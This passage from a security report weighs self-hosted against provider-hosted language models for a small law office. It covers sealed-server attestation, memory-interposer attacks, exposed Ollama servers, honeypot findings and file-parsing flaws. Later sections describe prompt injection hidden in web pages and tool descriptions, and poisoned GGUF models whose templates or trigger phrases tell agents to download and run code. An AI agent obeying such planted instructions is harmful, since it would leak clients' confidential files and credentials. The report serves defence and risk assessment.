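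The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Cathedral tested the systems under Anthropic's programme for outsiders to report vulnerabilities, and says it kept its access to data to a minimum. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security and of not disclosing all its testing. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* that, according to Anthropic, Cathedral spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to a supplier's. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off access the same day.

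If Anthropic's account is right, the incident is fairly reassuring for anyone who sends the company confidential questions. The intruders entered the company but not the systems that hold conversations, and somebody noticed them. An intruder in the law office's storeroom server would probably find the chat history, document index and keys on one machine, with nobody watching. But Anthropic's customers have only its word about what Cathedral didn't reach, and they depend on suppliers whose names they don't know, since neither company has identified the software involved.

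### From office software to AI servers

SharePoint servers and VPNs often accept connections from the internet because people need to use them from outside the office. If everyone works at the same address, a model server doesn't have to accept those connections, and the contractor can limit access to the five desks. Staying off the internet, which CISA advised for SharePoint servers in an emergency, can be the normal arrangement for a model server, although internet scans have found that many owners expose theirs anyway.

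The arrangement becomes harder to maintain when a lawyer wants to use the model from home. A common solution is a VPN, and At-Bay's findings then apply directly to the office. If staff already use a VPN to reach their case files, running a model behind it adds little ransomware risk. Moving the model to a provider doesn't remove much risk either, because an attacker can still enter through the VPN and encrypt the files. The case for a provider is much stronger for an office that already uses hosted services for its documents and email, because a model in the storeroom may be the first server it has ever had to defend.

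Inference servers are also newer than SharePoint and change quickly, so serious flaws are probably more common in them. That favours a provider with staff to find and fix the flaws. However, AI providers are young companies too, and Microsoft's long experience of running SharePoint Online is weak evidence of how well they protect their services. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* describes how an employee of an Anthropic contractor used privileged access to get into Mythos, a model Anthropic had restricted partly because it was so good at exploiting software flaws. The employee wanted the model, but the security of customers' data also depends on how carefully a provider limits its contractors' access.

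### A comparison that would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be the yearly number of incidents per deployment for self-hosted and cloud-hosted models, among organisations of similar size and exposure. A study might follow law firms with five to ten staff and record whether each firm's system accepts connections from the internet, what tools the model can use and what else is on the same network. An intrusion at a provider would count once for each customer whose data the intruder reached. The Storm-0558 intrusion would therefore count 22 times, once for each organisation affected. Cathedral's intrusion would not count at all if the study included only stolen conversations and Anthropic's account is correct.

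Such a study would have to be large. If 1% of self-hosted systems and 0.5% of cloud-hosted ones suffered an intrusion each year, researchers would need to follow about 4,700 of each for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. An insurer could run a study of that size. At-Bay's reports draw on more than 100,000 policy years, and the company already collects information about customers' technology before anything goes wrong. It would also need to record who runs each customer's AI model.

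Insurance claims would still leave out some intrusions, probably more among self-hosters. A law office that keeps poor logs may never learn that somebody copied its chat history, so it wouldn't file a claim.

The risk of using a provider is harder to measure because there are so few large AI providers. If five of them went four years without losing any customer's conversations, those 20 provider-years without a failure would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a risk of up to about 14% a year for each provider. For now, a clean record is not enough evidence, so an office choosing a provider has to look at how the service works and what its staff can read.

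## The middle position: provider servers that the provider cannot read

A provider's staff can normally read customers' prompts because whoever administers a server can read its memory. Confidential computing aims to prevent this. The provider still owns and runs the machine, but the processor encrypts part of the memory, and the customer can check remotely which program is running there. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* describes this as separating the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it and from the customer who controls the data. If it works, the law office can use a large hosted model that someone else maintains, and the provider can't read the case files.

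### From the lawyer's laptop to the sealed server and back

Suppose a lawyer wants to ask a hosted model about a client's planned merger. Before the question leaves the laptop, the provider's server starts a trusted execution environment, often a whole virtual machine (a software-defined computer running inside a physical one). A unit in the processor encrypts everything the virtual machine writes to memory, and the key never leaves the chip. An administrator who copies that memory gets scrambled data.

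As the software loads, the processor computes a hash of it, called a measurement. If somebody adds a line that saves prompts to a file, the measurement changes. The software also generates a new pair of keys and keeps the private one in the sealed memory. The processor then signs a report, called an attestation, containing the measurement, the public key and the processor's firmware version. The signing key comes from a secret the manufacturer built into the chip.

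The laptop checks that the signature leads back to the chip maker, that the firmware is current and that the measurement matches the software it expects. Once all three checks pass, it uses the public key in the report to agree on a session key and encrypt the question. The public key must be in the report because a dishonest provider could otherwise pass on a genuine attestation from a sealed machine while giving the laptop an ordinary machine's key.

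The model works on plain text inside the sealed memory, and the server encrypts the answer before sending it back. The hardware does little to guarantee that the conversation is then deleted. The customer relies on the measured software for that, which is safe only if somebody has inspected the software for code that stores or forwards data.

### What the seal costs in speed

At Stanford, Biderman and colleagues built a prototype of this procedure, called Secure Minions, on an Nvidia H100 and an AMD processor. The client and the server first agree on a new key for each session, so someone who steals a long-term key later can't decrypt old conversations. The client then requests attestations from both chips and compares the server's software with a published hash. Each message carries a counter, which prevents an attacker from resending an old message.

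Checking the attestations adds two to six seconds at the start of each chat. After that, the slowdown depends mainly on how often the processor sends instructions to the graphics chip, because it must encrypt each one. Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured this on the newer B200 in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. Sending an instruction took 15.7 microseconds with the protection on and 3.45 with it off. Their test program sent about 181 instructions per step, and the protection made each step 2.4 times as long. When they recorded the instructions in advance and sent them all in one batch, the protection made each step only 4% longer.

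| Set-up | Loss of speed | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, H100, 4 to 16 requests at once | 28.5% | Biderman and colleagues |
| 8 billion parameters, same conditions | 4.6% | Biderman and colleagues |
| 32 billion parameters, H100, average over many loads | 0.3% | Biderman and colleagues |
| One B200, standard software | 35–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| One B200, adjusted software | Under 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
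| 229 billion parameters, four B200s, adjusted software | About 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which benefits from low figures, but the earlier Stanford results for larger models are just as low. The studies disagree about whether the slowdown is worse on busy servers. Biderman and colleagues found that it grew considerably with 32 or more simultaneous requests, whereas *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that larger batches reduce it because the graphics chip spends more time computing. Software settings may explain the difference. Either way, speed is no longer a good reason for a provider to leave its servers unsealed.

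Homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on data without decrypting it, would make the seal unnecessary, but it is still far too slow for large models. At the speed TurboFHE (You et al.) reached on eight H100s, an 8,000-token contract would take 26 minutes to process before the model wrote the first word of its answer. Multi-party computation divides the work among several companies so that no single company can read the data. *OTRO* (2026) describes both methods as too slow for interactive use.

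### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

The best-known sealed service is Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which Apple introduced in 2024 for requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists five requirements. A server must keep nothing after it answers, technical measures must enforce the privacy rules, and administrators may not look inside a running server. Attackers must be unable to single out one user's requests, and outsiders must be able to verify all of this.

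Until June 2026, PCC ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's own data centres. Apple then extended it to Google's cloud, on servers with Intel processors and Nvidia graphics chips, to run models Apple had developed with the help of Google's Gemini technology. Apple still controls the software, and its devices reject any server running software it has not approved. Apple also keeps a permanent ledger of every Google machine in the service. For the components that could leak the most, chips from at least two independent manufacturers must attest to the software. Google's contribution includes a security chip called Titan and open-source software for the underlying machines, according to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026).

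Apple launched the Google version as a preview and said it would phase in the full protections over the summer. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that Apple's original servers would keep running alongside it and that an updated security guide was due later in the year. Preview users therefore had to trust protections that Apple had described but might not yet have switched on.

Apple publishes the software so that outsiders can attack it, and at least one has succeeded. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes how Drinor, a researcher at the security firm, ran a genuine copy of PCC in Apple's public test environment and found a flaw in the program that sets up a server as it starts. An attacker who controlled the set-up could write files with administrator rights and redirect the server's operating records to another machine. Apple paid $150,000 for the discovery.

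The flaw was in software that Apple had published and approved, so an iPhone checking the attestation would presumably have accepted that software. Even so, the law office is probably safer with software that outsiders can test than with a service whose code they have never seen. PCC is of limited use to the office anyway, because it handles requests from Apple's own AI features and the office can't install a model of its choice there.

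### Google's Private AI Compute

Google launched a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It runs Gemini models on Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, with sealed AMD processors handling the traffic to and from them. A relay run by another company hides the user's internet address, so someone who broke into a server would struggle to find a particular person's requests. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) states that nobody but the user can access the data, "including Google".

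Google commissioned an audit of its Private AI Compute system, on which ten consultants from NCC Group spent 100 working days. Their report, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), found strong protection against a rogue employee, but concluded that Google as a whole could still expose the data if it decided to.

The phone relied on a central Google system to verify the hardware's attestation. That system then gave the server access to a particular Google key, and the phone checked that the server could use it. Google could make this system approve an altered server that copied every prompt. Anderson and colleagues consider some power of this kind unavoidable, since Google also designs the TPUs and could build a leak into the chip.

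A curious engineer at Google can't read the law office's merger question, but a government order is addressed to the company, which has the means to comply. Apple's arrangement makes secret compliance harder because the device checks the server against a public record of approved software. However, Apple writes both the server's software and the device software that checks it.

Google has since moved closer to Apple's approach. *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Google published a tamper-proof record of its server software and the results of another independent audit. Devices will be able to check that the software is authentic before sending anything.

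At the same time, Google announced that the service, which had erased everything at the end of each task, would gain a lasting memory. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) presents this as a way to carry context from one device to another. Google will store the memory encrypted, and only the user's devices will hold the keys. A court could order Google to hand over the stored files, but they would be unreadable without one of those devices. The plain text would still exist briefly in the sealed server whenever the model used it, so an intruder there might get months of context along with the latest question.

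### What the customer still has to trust

Sealing a server means a customer has to trust fewer people, but they still have to trust the chip maker. Anyone who obtains the secret from which a chip derives its signing keys can produce a valid attestation for a server with no protection. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted that secret from AMD's EPYC Milan, the first generation of processors with the company's current sealing technology. They needed control of the server's software and firmware, which a provider has, but they didn't have to open the case. With the secret, they could forge an attestation showing any firmware version, including one newer than the chip was running.

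New firmware can't make a chip trustworthy again after such a theft because the secret is built into the hardware. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan, so the sensible response for a customer is to refuse servers of that generation. Google's newest sealed system, the TPU 8tx, uses AMD's fifth generation, according to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*. But NCC Group's audit of Private AI Compute left the AMD platform out of its scope, as many audits of such services might, so the customer has to rely on AMD and independent researchers for assurance about that platform.

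The customer must also trust the software behind the measurement. A hash identifies a program without showing what it does, so customers who are given only hashes must rely on the provider's description of the program. Google at first published only hashes, although it gave the auditors access to source code. Biderman and colleagues ran Secure Minions on Microsoft's cloud, where part of the virtual machine's software was closed-source, and acknowledged that their demonstration therefore required trust in Microsoft.

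Finally, someone has to check the attestation. In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026*, Buterin notes that attackers break sealed hardware "all the time", but he still expects it to reduce leaks greatly if the user's own machine verifies the signatures. A provider that supplies the app could also supply an update that skips the check, so the law office would be better protected by an open-source client that its contractor installs and updates separately.

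### Attacks through the memory slots

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a server's memory and its motherboard. All three require someone to open the machine.

| Attack | Hardware affected | Cost of equipment | Vendor's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel and AMD servers | Under €50 | Intel: outside the protection it offers |
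| WireTap | Intel servers with an older type of memory | About $1,000 | Intel: outside its threat model |
| TEE.fail | Intel and AMD servers with current memory | Under $1,000 | Both: out of scope; AMD plans no fix |

The low prices were a surprise. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier estimate of $170,000 for this kind of equipment and shows that a hobbyist can assemble it from second-hand parts. KU Leuven, whose researchers developed Battering RAM with colleagues in Birmingham, says the attack requires only limited access to the motherboard and leaves no trace. The WireTap figure comes from The Hacker News (2025).

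The attacks work because server processors encrypt the same data at the same address to the same value until the key changes. An attacker who watches the memory traffic can recognise repeated encrypted values and gradually work out what some of them stand for. Battering RAM instead makes the processor treat two addresses as the same location. Intel's earlier chips for personal computers varied the encryption with every write, but they could protect only 512 megabytes. Chipmakers gave up that safeguard to cover the much larger memory of servers.

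Chuang and colleagues used TEE.fail to extract an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine. With it, they could run an unprotected program and present it as sealed. They also passed Nvidia's check by presenting an attestation from a graphics chip in a different computer.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) reaffirmed that physical attacks of this type are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) took the same position. Intel offers an optional integrity mode on newer processors that gives some extra protection against methods like Battering RAM. A full fix requires a new encryption unit in the processor, and Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, thinks it unrealistic to wait for one.

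The vendors' position is reasonable if the server is in a guarded data centre and the customer is worried about remote intruders or administrators misusing their software access. It is harder to accept if the customer wants to avoid trusting the provider, because the provider employs the guards and the maintenance staff. With the seal in place, someone at the provider who wants to read a customer's prompts has to tamper with the hardware. That will deter most employees, but perhaps not an intelligence agency with the provider's cooperation.

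An attacker can also forge an attestation by extracting a key from a machine they bought and then pretending that the machine belongs to a trusted provider. An ordinary attestation shows that a chip is genuine but not who has custody of it. In Sakurai's proposal, the provider signs a certificate for the unique identifier of each chip it owns, and the client rejects any chip without one. The check adds about five milliseconds. Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors, and Apple's ledger of Google's machines serves the same purpose. None of these measures helps if the attacker works inside the data centre.

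### The same chip in the storeroom

A law office that buys a server with sealed memory gets less protection from it than a cloud customer does. In a data centre, guards and locked cages keep strangers away from the memory slots. The office keeps its server in a storeroom, and the most likely attackers are people who can open the door. A contractor left alone for an hour could fit an interposer, let the server run as usual and collect the results at the next visit.

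An ordinary burglar who steals a server gets the contents of its drives but not its memory, which clears soon after the server is unplugged. Sealed memory doesn't protect the drives, so they need disk encryption, often with the keys held in a chip called a TPM.

The seal would still have some value in the office, because it can protect a program's memory from malware that has taken over the rest of the machine and from a contractor who logs in remotely. However, the office would have to pay for suitable hardware. *OTRO* lists Nvidia's H100, B200 and RTX Pro 6000 as graphics chips with the feature, none of which is an ordinary consumer card.

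The office would do better to run an open-weight model of its choice in a sealed virtual machine on a rented server. The hosting company would guard the hardware, but its administrators could not read the prompts. InfoQ reports that Google began offering such machines with the RTX Pro 6000 GPU as a preview in 2026. They should be affordable to more customers than machines with an H100. As with any rented server, the office would still have to update the software, and the hosting company could withdraw the machine.

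### Evidence that would justify trusting the seal

The evidence for protection against rogue employees is fairly good. NCC Group examined that threat in detail at Google, and Apple lets outsiders search for flaws in the software its servers run. The evidence is much weaker for protection against a provider that acts against its own customers, by choice or under a secret order.

Better evidence would start with source code from which anyone could rebuild the server's software and get the published hash. Inspectors could then search the source for code that stores prompts, instead of reverse-engineering the finished program. The client needs testing too. An outside laboratory could check whether it refuses to connect to a server with one altered file, a server with outdated firmware, and a server with a genuine chip that the provider doesn't own. Hardware audits would have to cover the processor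 platform and physical access to the machines, with a test team posing as maintenance staff.

A legal dispute would be an even better test. When a court ordered OpenAI to preserve its users' chats in 2025, the company could comply because it had them. A sealed provider under the same order would have to show the judge that it held nothing readable. The judge might then order it to install software that keeps a copy. If the provider has to publish every new version before clients will accept it, outsiders could discover the change and customers could stop sending data. If it can approve a version privately, customers' privacy depends on whether the provider is willing and legally able to refuse the order.

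## Ways into a self-hosted model server: open ports, hostile files and agents

A law office that runs its own model administers the server, so it no longer has to trust a provider's staff but does have to keep outsiders off the machine. They can get in through insecure network settings, malicious model files that the contractor downloads, or malicious content that the model reads while it works.

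### From one machine to every network

A server program listens for requests at a network address and a port. If the address is 127.0.0.1, known as loopback, the program receives requests only from other programs on the same computer. The address 0.0.0.0 covers every network connection the computer has. In Ollama, changing one setting, OLLAMA_HOST, switches between the two. On a rented server with a public internet address, switching to 0.0.0.0 opens the model to the whole internet unless a firewall blocks the port. In an office, it normally opens the model only to other devices in the building, because the router blocks incoming internet connections unless someone has configured it to allow them.

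Sources disagree about whether Ollama accepts connections from other machines by default or only after its owner changes a setting. According to *Bleeding Llama* (2026), the security firm Cyera's warning about a flaw in the program, Ollama listens on 0.0.0.0 (all network interfaces) by default. Ollama's own documentation, which settles the question for an ordinary installation, gives the default as 127.0.0.1, port 11434. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7482*, a record of the same flaw, also describes default installations as reachable only from the local machine.

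Containers probably explain the confusion. A container packages a program so that it runs separately from the rest of the computer, and Ollama's documentation includes an example command that publishes port 11434 from one. Docker, which makes the best-known container software, warns that publishing a port is "insecure by default" because it opens the port to the outside world, not just the host computer. Adding 127.0.0.1 to the command prevents this. Cyera counts 100 million downloads of Ollama's container, so many owners may have opened their server without changing OLLAMA_HOST.

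A server can also be open while Ollama still listens on loopback. The documentation shows how to put the model behind a proxy, a program that receives requests and passes them on. The example proxy accepts unencrypted traffic on port 80 and doesn't require a password, so anyone who can reach it can use the model.

LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) describes how people expose their servers when they want to use the model from another machine. They set the address to 0.0.0.0 because that works, and leave it that way. LeakIX blames the developers for not shipping secure defaults, which is only partly fair because the default address is already the safe one. However, Ollama has no password to protect the server once its owner changes that address.

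If a server has no password, a stranger can download, delete and create models as well as query them. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* lists the commands and describes deleting a model from a test server with one request. An intruder could replace the law office's contract model with one of the same name that has standing instructions to overlook termination clauses. Nobody would notice until a lawyer checked a summary against the contract.

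Ollama's interface has no command for reading the document index or old chats, which other programs usually store. But if the contractor also exposes the program that searches the case files, a stranger can ask it about a client. *Silent Brothers*, by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security firm SentinelOne, describes the combination of open access and connected tools as the most severe risk. It found that 48% of exposed servers advertised support for tools. This figure overstates the danger, because a server can advertise that its model is able to request tools even if the owner hasn't connected any.

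### How many servers are open

Published counts of exposed Ollama servers range from just over 1,000 to about 300,000. SentinelLABS looked for these servers with Censys, a company that scans the internet. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) cites another long-running scan by Xu and colleagues, and a search on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices.

| Source | What the figure covers | Ollama servers |
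|---|---|---|
| SentinelLABS and Censys | Everything seen over 293 days | 175,108 |
| Xu and colleagues | Everything seen over 362 days | 152,137 |
| LeakIX | February 2026 | 12,000 |
| *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* | One Shodan query, April 2026 | Over 25,000 |
| Elzer and colleagues | One Shodan query, 2026 | Nearly 20,000 |
| Cyera | May 2026, no method given | About 300,000 |

The two largest scans are running totals, so they include servers that have since disappeared. About 63,000 of SentinelLABS's hosts (36%) appeared only once. Some belonged to people who opened a port briefly. Others may be repeats, because home internet connections often change address. If the scan identified machines by address, as scans normally do, a home server whose address changed weekly would count as 42 hosts over 293 days.

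Only 13% of the hosts, about 23,000, appeared in more than 100 observations. This persistent core is close in size to the Shodan snapshots, so 20,000 to 25,000 is a reasonable estimate of how many Ollama servers were open at a given moment. Cyera's figure is higher than either running total, so it is unlikely to be right for Ollama alone. It would be plausible for model servers of every kind, since *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) counted 320,102 public services across 15 programs.

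The snapshots don't show rapid growth either. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* compares its count of 25,000 open servers with the 1,139 that Cisco's researchers found on Shodan in September 2025, and argues that better indexing cannot explain a 22-fold rise. But SentinelLABS found its core of 23,000 in scans that covered much of 2025, so Shodan probably missed most of the open servers that September.

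The law office can't use any of these numbers to estimate how likely it is to make the same mistake, because scanners can't detect servers whose owners kept them closed. The 25,000 open Ollama installations would be 2.5% of the total if there are a million, but only 0.25% if there are ten million. Download counts don't help much, since one person may download the program many times.

Researchers would need to sample self-hosters whether or not their servers are visible from outside, and test each machine. If 2% of servers were open to the internet, a sample of about 3,000 would estimate that share to within half a percentage point. The study should also record how many private servers accept requests from the whole office network without a password. That share is probably far larger, and it matters once malware infects a single laptop on that network. Volunteers would be more careful than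 average, so Ollama would be better placed to draw a fair sample because it sends automatic updates to Mac and Windows users.

### What strangers do when they find one

Researchers study attackers with honeypots, which are decoys that nobody has a legitimate reason to contact. Elzer and colleagues built one called Ollure, which imitates Ollama's interface without running a model. They ran two copies on a commercial cloud in Frankfurt and two on a university network for 84 days from 29 June 2026. The four decoys received 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses.

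| Request | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| List the models or give the software version | 230,841 | 79.4% |
| Process a prompt or other text | 56,063 | 19.3% |
| Download a model | 3,832 | 1.3% |
| Create, upload or delete a model | 151 | 0.05% |

Most visitors were surveying what was exposed, and some were research scanners such as Shodan and Censys. More than half of the prompts were simple arithmetic, such as seven times eight, probably to confirm that a working model was answering. ThaiCERT's *Over 91,000 AI Attack Attempts Detected, Targeting Ollama and OpenAI-Related Systems* describes a similar campaign that used a question about the number of US states to learn which models were exposed. Only 19 of the prompts sent to Ollure were requests for something harmful, such as a recipe for methamphetamine.

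About 9,600 requests specified models that run in the cloud. Ollama can forward prompts to these models through the owner's account, so a stranger could run up charges on a server that appears to be free.

The rarer requests were worse. Fifty-five download requests contained file paths to places where a server might store passwords, cloud credentials or private keys for logging in to other machines. Some visitors tried to install software that mines cryptocurrency. Others tried to create models under the names of well-known ones, or to plant a message asking users for a bitcoin donation. Five requests involved a persona called Drakonchik, meant to recruit students for a "sovereign AI" institute.

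These attempts are a tiny share of the traffic, but an open server has to withstand all of them. During the 84 days, 11 addresses tried to create a model on each of the cloud decoys, about one every eight days, while only two or three did on the university decoys. Ollure doesn't run anything, so it can't show how many attacks would have succeeded on a real server. A visitor who wanted a thoughtful answer would also soon have realised it was fake.

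In *InferD*, Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026) ran a wider set of decoys on one server for eight weeks, and the first probes arrived within hours. Of 24,192 requests, 601 carried a program for stealing credentials. Those 601 came from three addresses and targeted an imitation of LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to several models and often stores their access keys.

LiteLLM has a function for testing whether a tool works, and in a vulnerable version this function starts whatever program the request names. The attackers named a Python program that would search the machine for keys to services such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud, then return them in the description of a made-up tool. A firewall that checks for suspicious outgoing connections would miss this, because the keys are sent in the reply to the attacker's request. Three days after the first version of the program appeared,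 the decoys received a second one that could also search Microsoft's cloud.

The three addresses are too few to show how common this attack is, but they show that someone is developing tools for it. An office might well install a gateway to control who uses its model. *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* (Palmer, 2026) reported two more flaws in the LiteLLM gateway that October, so the gateway needs the same protection as the server behind it.

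### How Bleeding Llama copies a server's memory

A flaw in Ollama, which Cyera's researchers named Bleeding Llama, lets a stranger copy parts of the server's memory. The flaw is in how Ollama reads GGUF, the usual file format for models that people run at home. A GGUF file contains tables of numbers and a list of their sizes. Vulnerable versions of Ollama used these sizes without checking how much data the file held.

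Suppose an attacker uploads a file that declares a table of one million numbers but contains only a thousand. When Ollama converts the file into a new model, it reads the thousand numbers and then keeps reading whatever is next in memory, which may be another user's prompt or an access key. It writes that data into the new model as the missing 999,000 numbers.

The attack takes three requests, which upload the file, create the model and send the finished model to a server the attacker controls. Ollama has a built-in command for each and doesn't require a password. The attacker can't choose what to copy, but almost any prompt from a law office would be valuable. Disk encryption doesn't prevent this because the text is copied from memory.

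Red Hat rates the flaw's severity at 9.1 out of 10 and notes that the risk is much greater when the server is open to the internet. A stranger cannot reach a server that listens only on loopback. If a server is shared by five desks without a password, malware on any of the five computers can exploit the flaw until the contractor installs the update. Ordinary hosted chat services don't give customers these commands for uploading and exporting models, so this risk comes with running the server oneself.

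llama.cpp has had flaws that could give an attacker control of the program itself. ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) reproduces the description of one from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), published on 26 November 2026. An attacker could write data into the wrong part of the server's memory without a password, and so crash it or run code. The flaw affects an optional component that, as Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, explains, spreads one model across several machines. The law office has a single server and no reason to turn this component on. Leaving it off would also have protected the office from NVD's *CVE-2026-34159*, an earlier flaw that gave attackers the same power.

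Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43631* describes a flaw in llama.cpp's main server that also depends on an optional setting, which puts an idle server to sleep. An attacker can exploit the flaw only in the brief moment when the server goes to sleep, and leaving the setting off removes the risk. Underhill's *DEF CON 34* (2026) reports ten llama.cpp vulnerabilities that researchers presented at a hacking conference in August. llama.cpp is written in C and C++, which leave programmers to prevent many memory errors themselves, so more flaws of this kind are likely.

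### Model files that run code

Even with every port closed, an owner can let an attack in by downloading a malicious model file. Some model files contain instructions for the computer as well as numbers. The oldest problem is pickle, a Python format for storing data. A pickle file describes how to rebuild the stored objects, and that description can include a command that runs when the file is opened.

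A newer problem comes from models with unusual designs, which need their own Python code to work. The widely used transformers library will download and run that code if the user sets the trust_remote_code option. The code then has the same access to the computer as any other program the user starts. In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) found such code in 36,697 of about 2.1 million repositories (1.74%) on Hugging Face, the largest of the five model-sharing sites they studied. Across all five sites, they found around 45,000 such repositories.

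Most of this code is probably harmless. When Siddiq and colleagues searched it for known signs of malware, the matches were mainly file formats and checks for virtual machines. With other tools, they found many careless programming habits, which could help an attacker but aren't evidence of an attack.

Few safeguards keep a malicious upload from running on a user's machine. Of the five sites, only Hugging Face scans uploads thoroughly, and it looks mainly for known patterns. None of them confines the code to a sandbox. Some developers wrongly think the option only lets the library read a model's description. An attacker who takes over a respected developer's account can also reach people who wouldn't download a model from a stranger.

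Safer formats, such as GGUF and Safetensors (which is common on Hugging Face), store the numbers without any Python code. The law office can find most popular models in these formats, so it loses very little by refusing pickle files and leaving trust_remote_code off.

A hostile model file can still attack the program that reads it. NVD's *CVE-2026-27940* describes how a hostile GGUF file could make llama.cpp write more than 500 bytes of the attacker's data beyond the memory set aside for it. llama.cpp's developers had already fixed a similar error in the same part of the program but missed some cases.

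Files in the safer formats also come with a chat template, a small program that arranges the conversation into the text the model reads. It can't normally take over the computer, but it can add instructions that never appear in the chat window. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face in November 2026. Five contained malicious GGUF models, with 2,428 downloads in total.

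Two model files came from an account called Mir2k, which had hidden a Windows program for controlling a computer remotely at the end of each file. Inference servers ignore anything after the last table of numbers, so the models worked normally. Later the attacker changed the templates so that the model began every answer with a command for the user to run, which would extract and start the hidden program. Models from another account responded to a trigger phrase by outputting instructions for any agent with command-line access to download and run a script.

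Safetensors prevents the first half of Mir2k's method, because its loader rejects files with extra data at the end. It doesn't prevent malicious templates, which come in a separate file. An office could have detected the change to Mir2k's files by comparing hashes only if it had recorded the hash of an earlier copy.

Five repositories in 3.27 million is reassuringly few, but Düzgün's scan looked only for particular hiding places, so five is a minimum. The scan also served to promote Düzgün's own detection tool. The Mir2k models were "uncensored" versions, which have had their safeguards removed, and a law office can avoid such models by downloading only from the original developer.

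### Instructions in web pages and agent add-ons

Prompt injection can also come from a web page that an agent loads, so the attacker doesn't need to connect to the server. The agent reads everything on the page, including white text on a white background that a human visitor wouldn't see. If that text includes an instruction to search the office's files for a client's name and put the results in the agent's next web request, the model may treat it as part of its task.

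Agent add-ons present a similar risk. Many use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect tools to models. Each add-on includes a description of what the tool does and when to use it, which the model reads like any other text. The description of a PDF converter could instruct the agent to read the office's password file first and include the contents in a field called "notes". The lawyer would see a correctly converted PDF. The add-on's code can also do harm, since it is ordinary software that often runs with the agent's access.

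Hammouchi and Lenzini cite evaluations in which agents often followed instructions hidden in tool descriptions. More capable models were more susceptible, and safety training gave little protection. A small model on the office's server might not be capable enough to carry out a hostile instruction, but the same limitation would make it fail at useful ones.

It is unclear how often attackers use these methods against self-hosted agents. Elzer and colleagues found no hidden instructions of this type in 84 days, but Ollure never read web pages or documents, so this is weak evidence that such attacks are rare. Visitors did try to make it use tools for reading and writing files.

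A hosted agent reads the same web pages but may have access to less, because it starts with only what the office uploads or connects, while an agent on the storeroom server may be able to reach the case files, the mail account and the office's keys. The office loses that advantage if it connects everything to the hosted agent.

Willison considers an agent dangerous when it reads text from strangers, has access to private data and can send data out. An agent that answers the law office's mail meets all three conditions. Removing any one of them makes data theft much harder, even if the model follows the instructions in a malicious email.

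### Which defence stops which attack

| Defence | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Listening on loopback only | Requests from the internet and the office network | Hostile files, hidden instructions, malware on the server itself |
| Proxy with passwords and encryption | Requests from anyone without a login | Stolen passwords, infected laptops that are already signed in |
| Blocking new outgoing connections | Bleeding Llama's final step, downloads of further malware, cryptocurrency mining | Data returned in a reply, damage inside the machine |
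| Sandbox | A hostile file or add-on reading the rest of the computer | Misuse of anything inside the sandbox |

Loopback alone would suit a single lawyer with a laptop. To serve five desks, the contractor can keep Ollama on loopback and put a proxy that requires a login on the same server. The proxy should use HTTPS, or anyone on the office network could read the prompts and passwords. Hou, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Mapping the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* that poorly configured encryption and missing passwords were both widespread. To test the setup, the contractor can use a phone on the mobile network to request the server's list of models. If a list comes back, the server is open to the internet.

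An inference server rarely needs to open outgoing connections, so the office can block nearly all of them. Hammouchi and Lenzini protected their decoys with a rule that let the server answer requests but dropped every new outgoing connection from the account that ran it. They applied the rule in the core of the operating system because container software changes the firewall directly, which can let a container connect anywhere even when the owner believes a firewall is in place. The contractor would have to make an exception to download a new model.

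Agents are harder to confine because they often need to search the web and send mail. The office should run the agent separately from the inference server, in a sandbox that contains only the files for the current matter. It could also use a separate agent, with no access to the internet or the mail account, to read documents from opposing parties.

Buterin's rule that a human must approve any message to someone else protects well against both hidden instructions and honest mistakes, but only while the lawyer reads each message and checks the address. Someone who approves fifty routine letters a day may stop looking, so the office would do better to require approval only for messages that go to new recipients or carry attachments.

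## Theft of the machine: what disk encryption stops and what it does not

A burglar who steals the law office's server may be able to read the document index and chat history. This depends mainly on whether the machine still has power and on how it gets the key that decrypts its drives.

### Off, asleep or running

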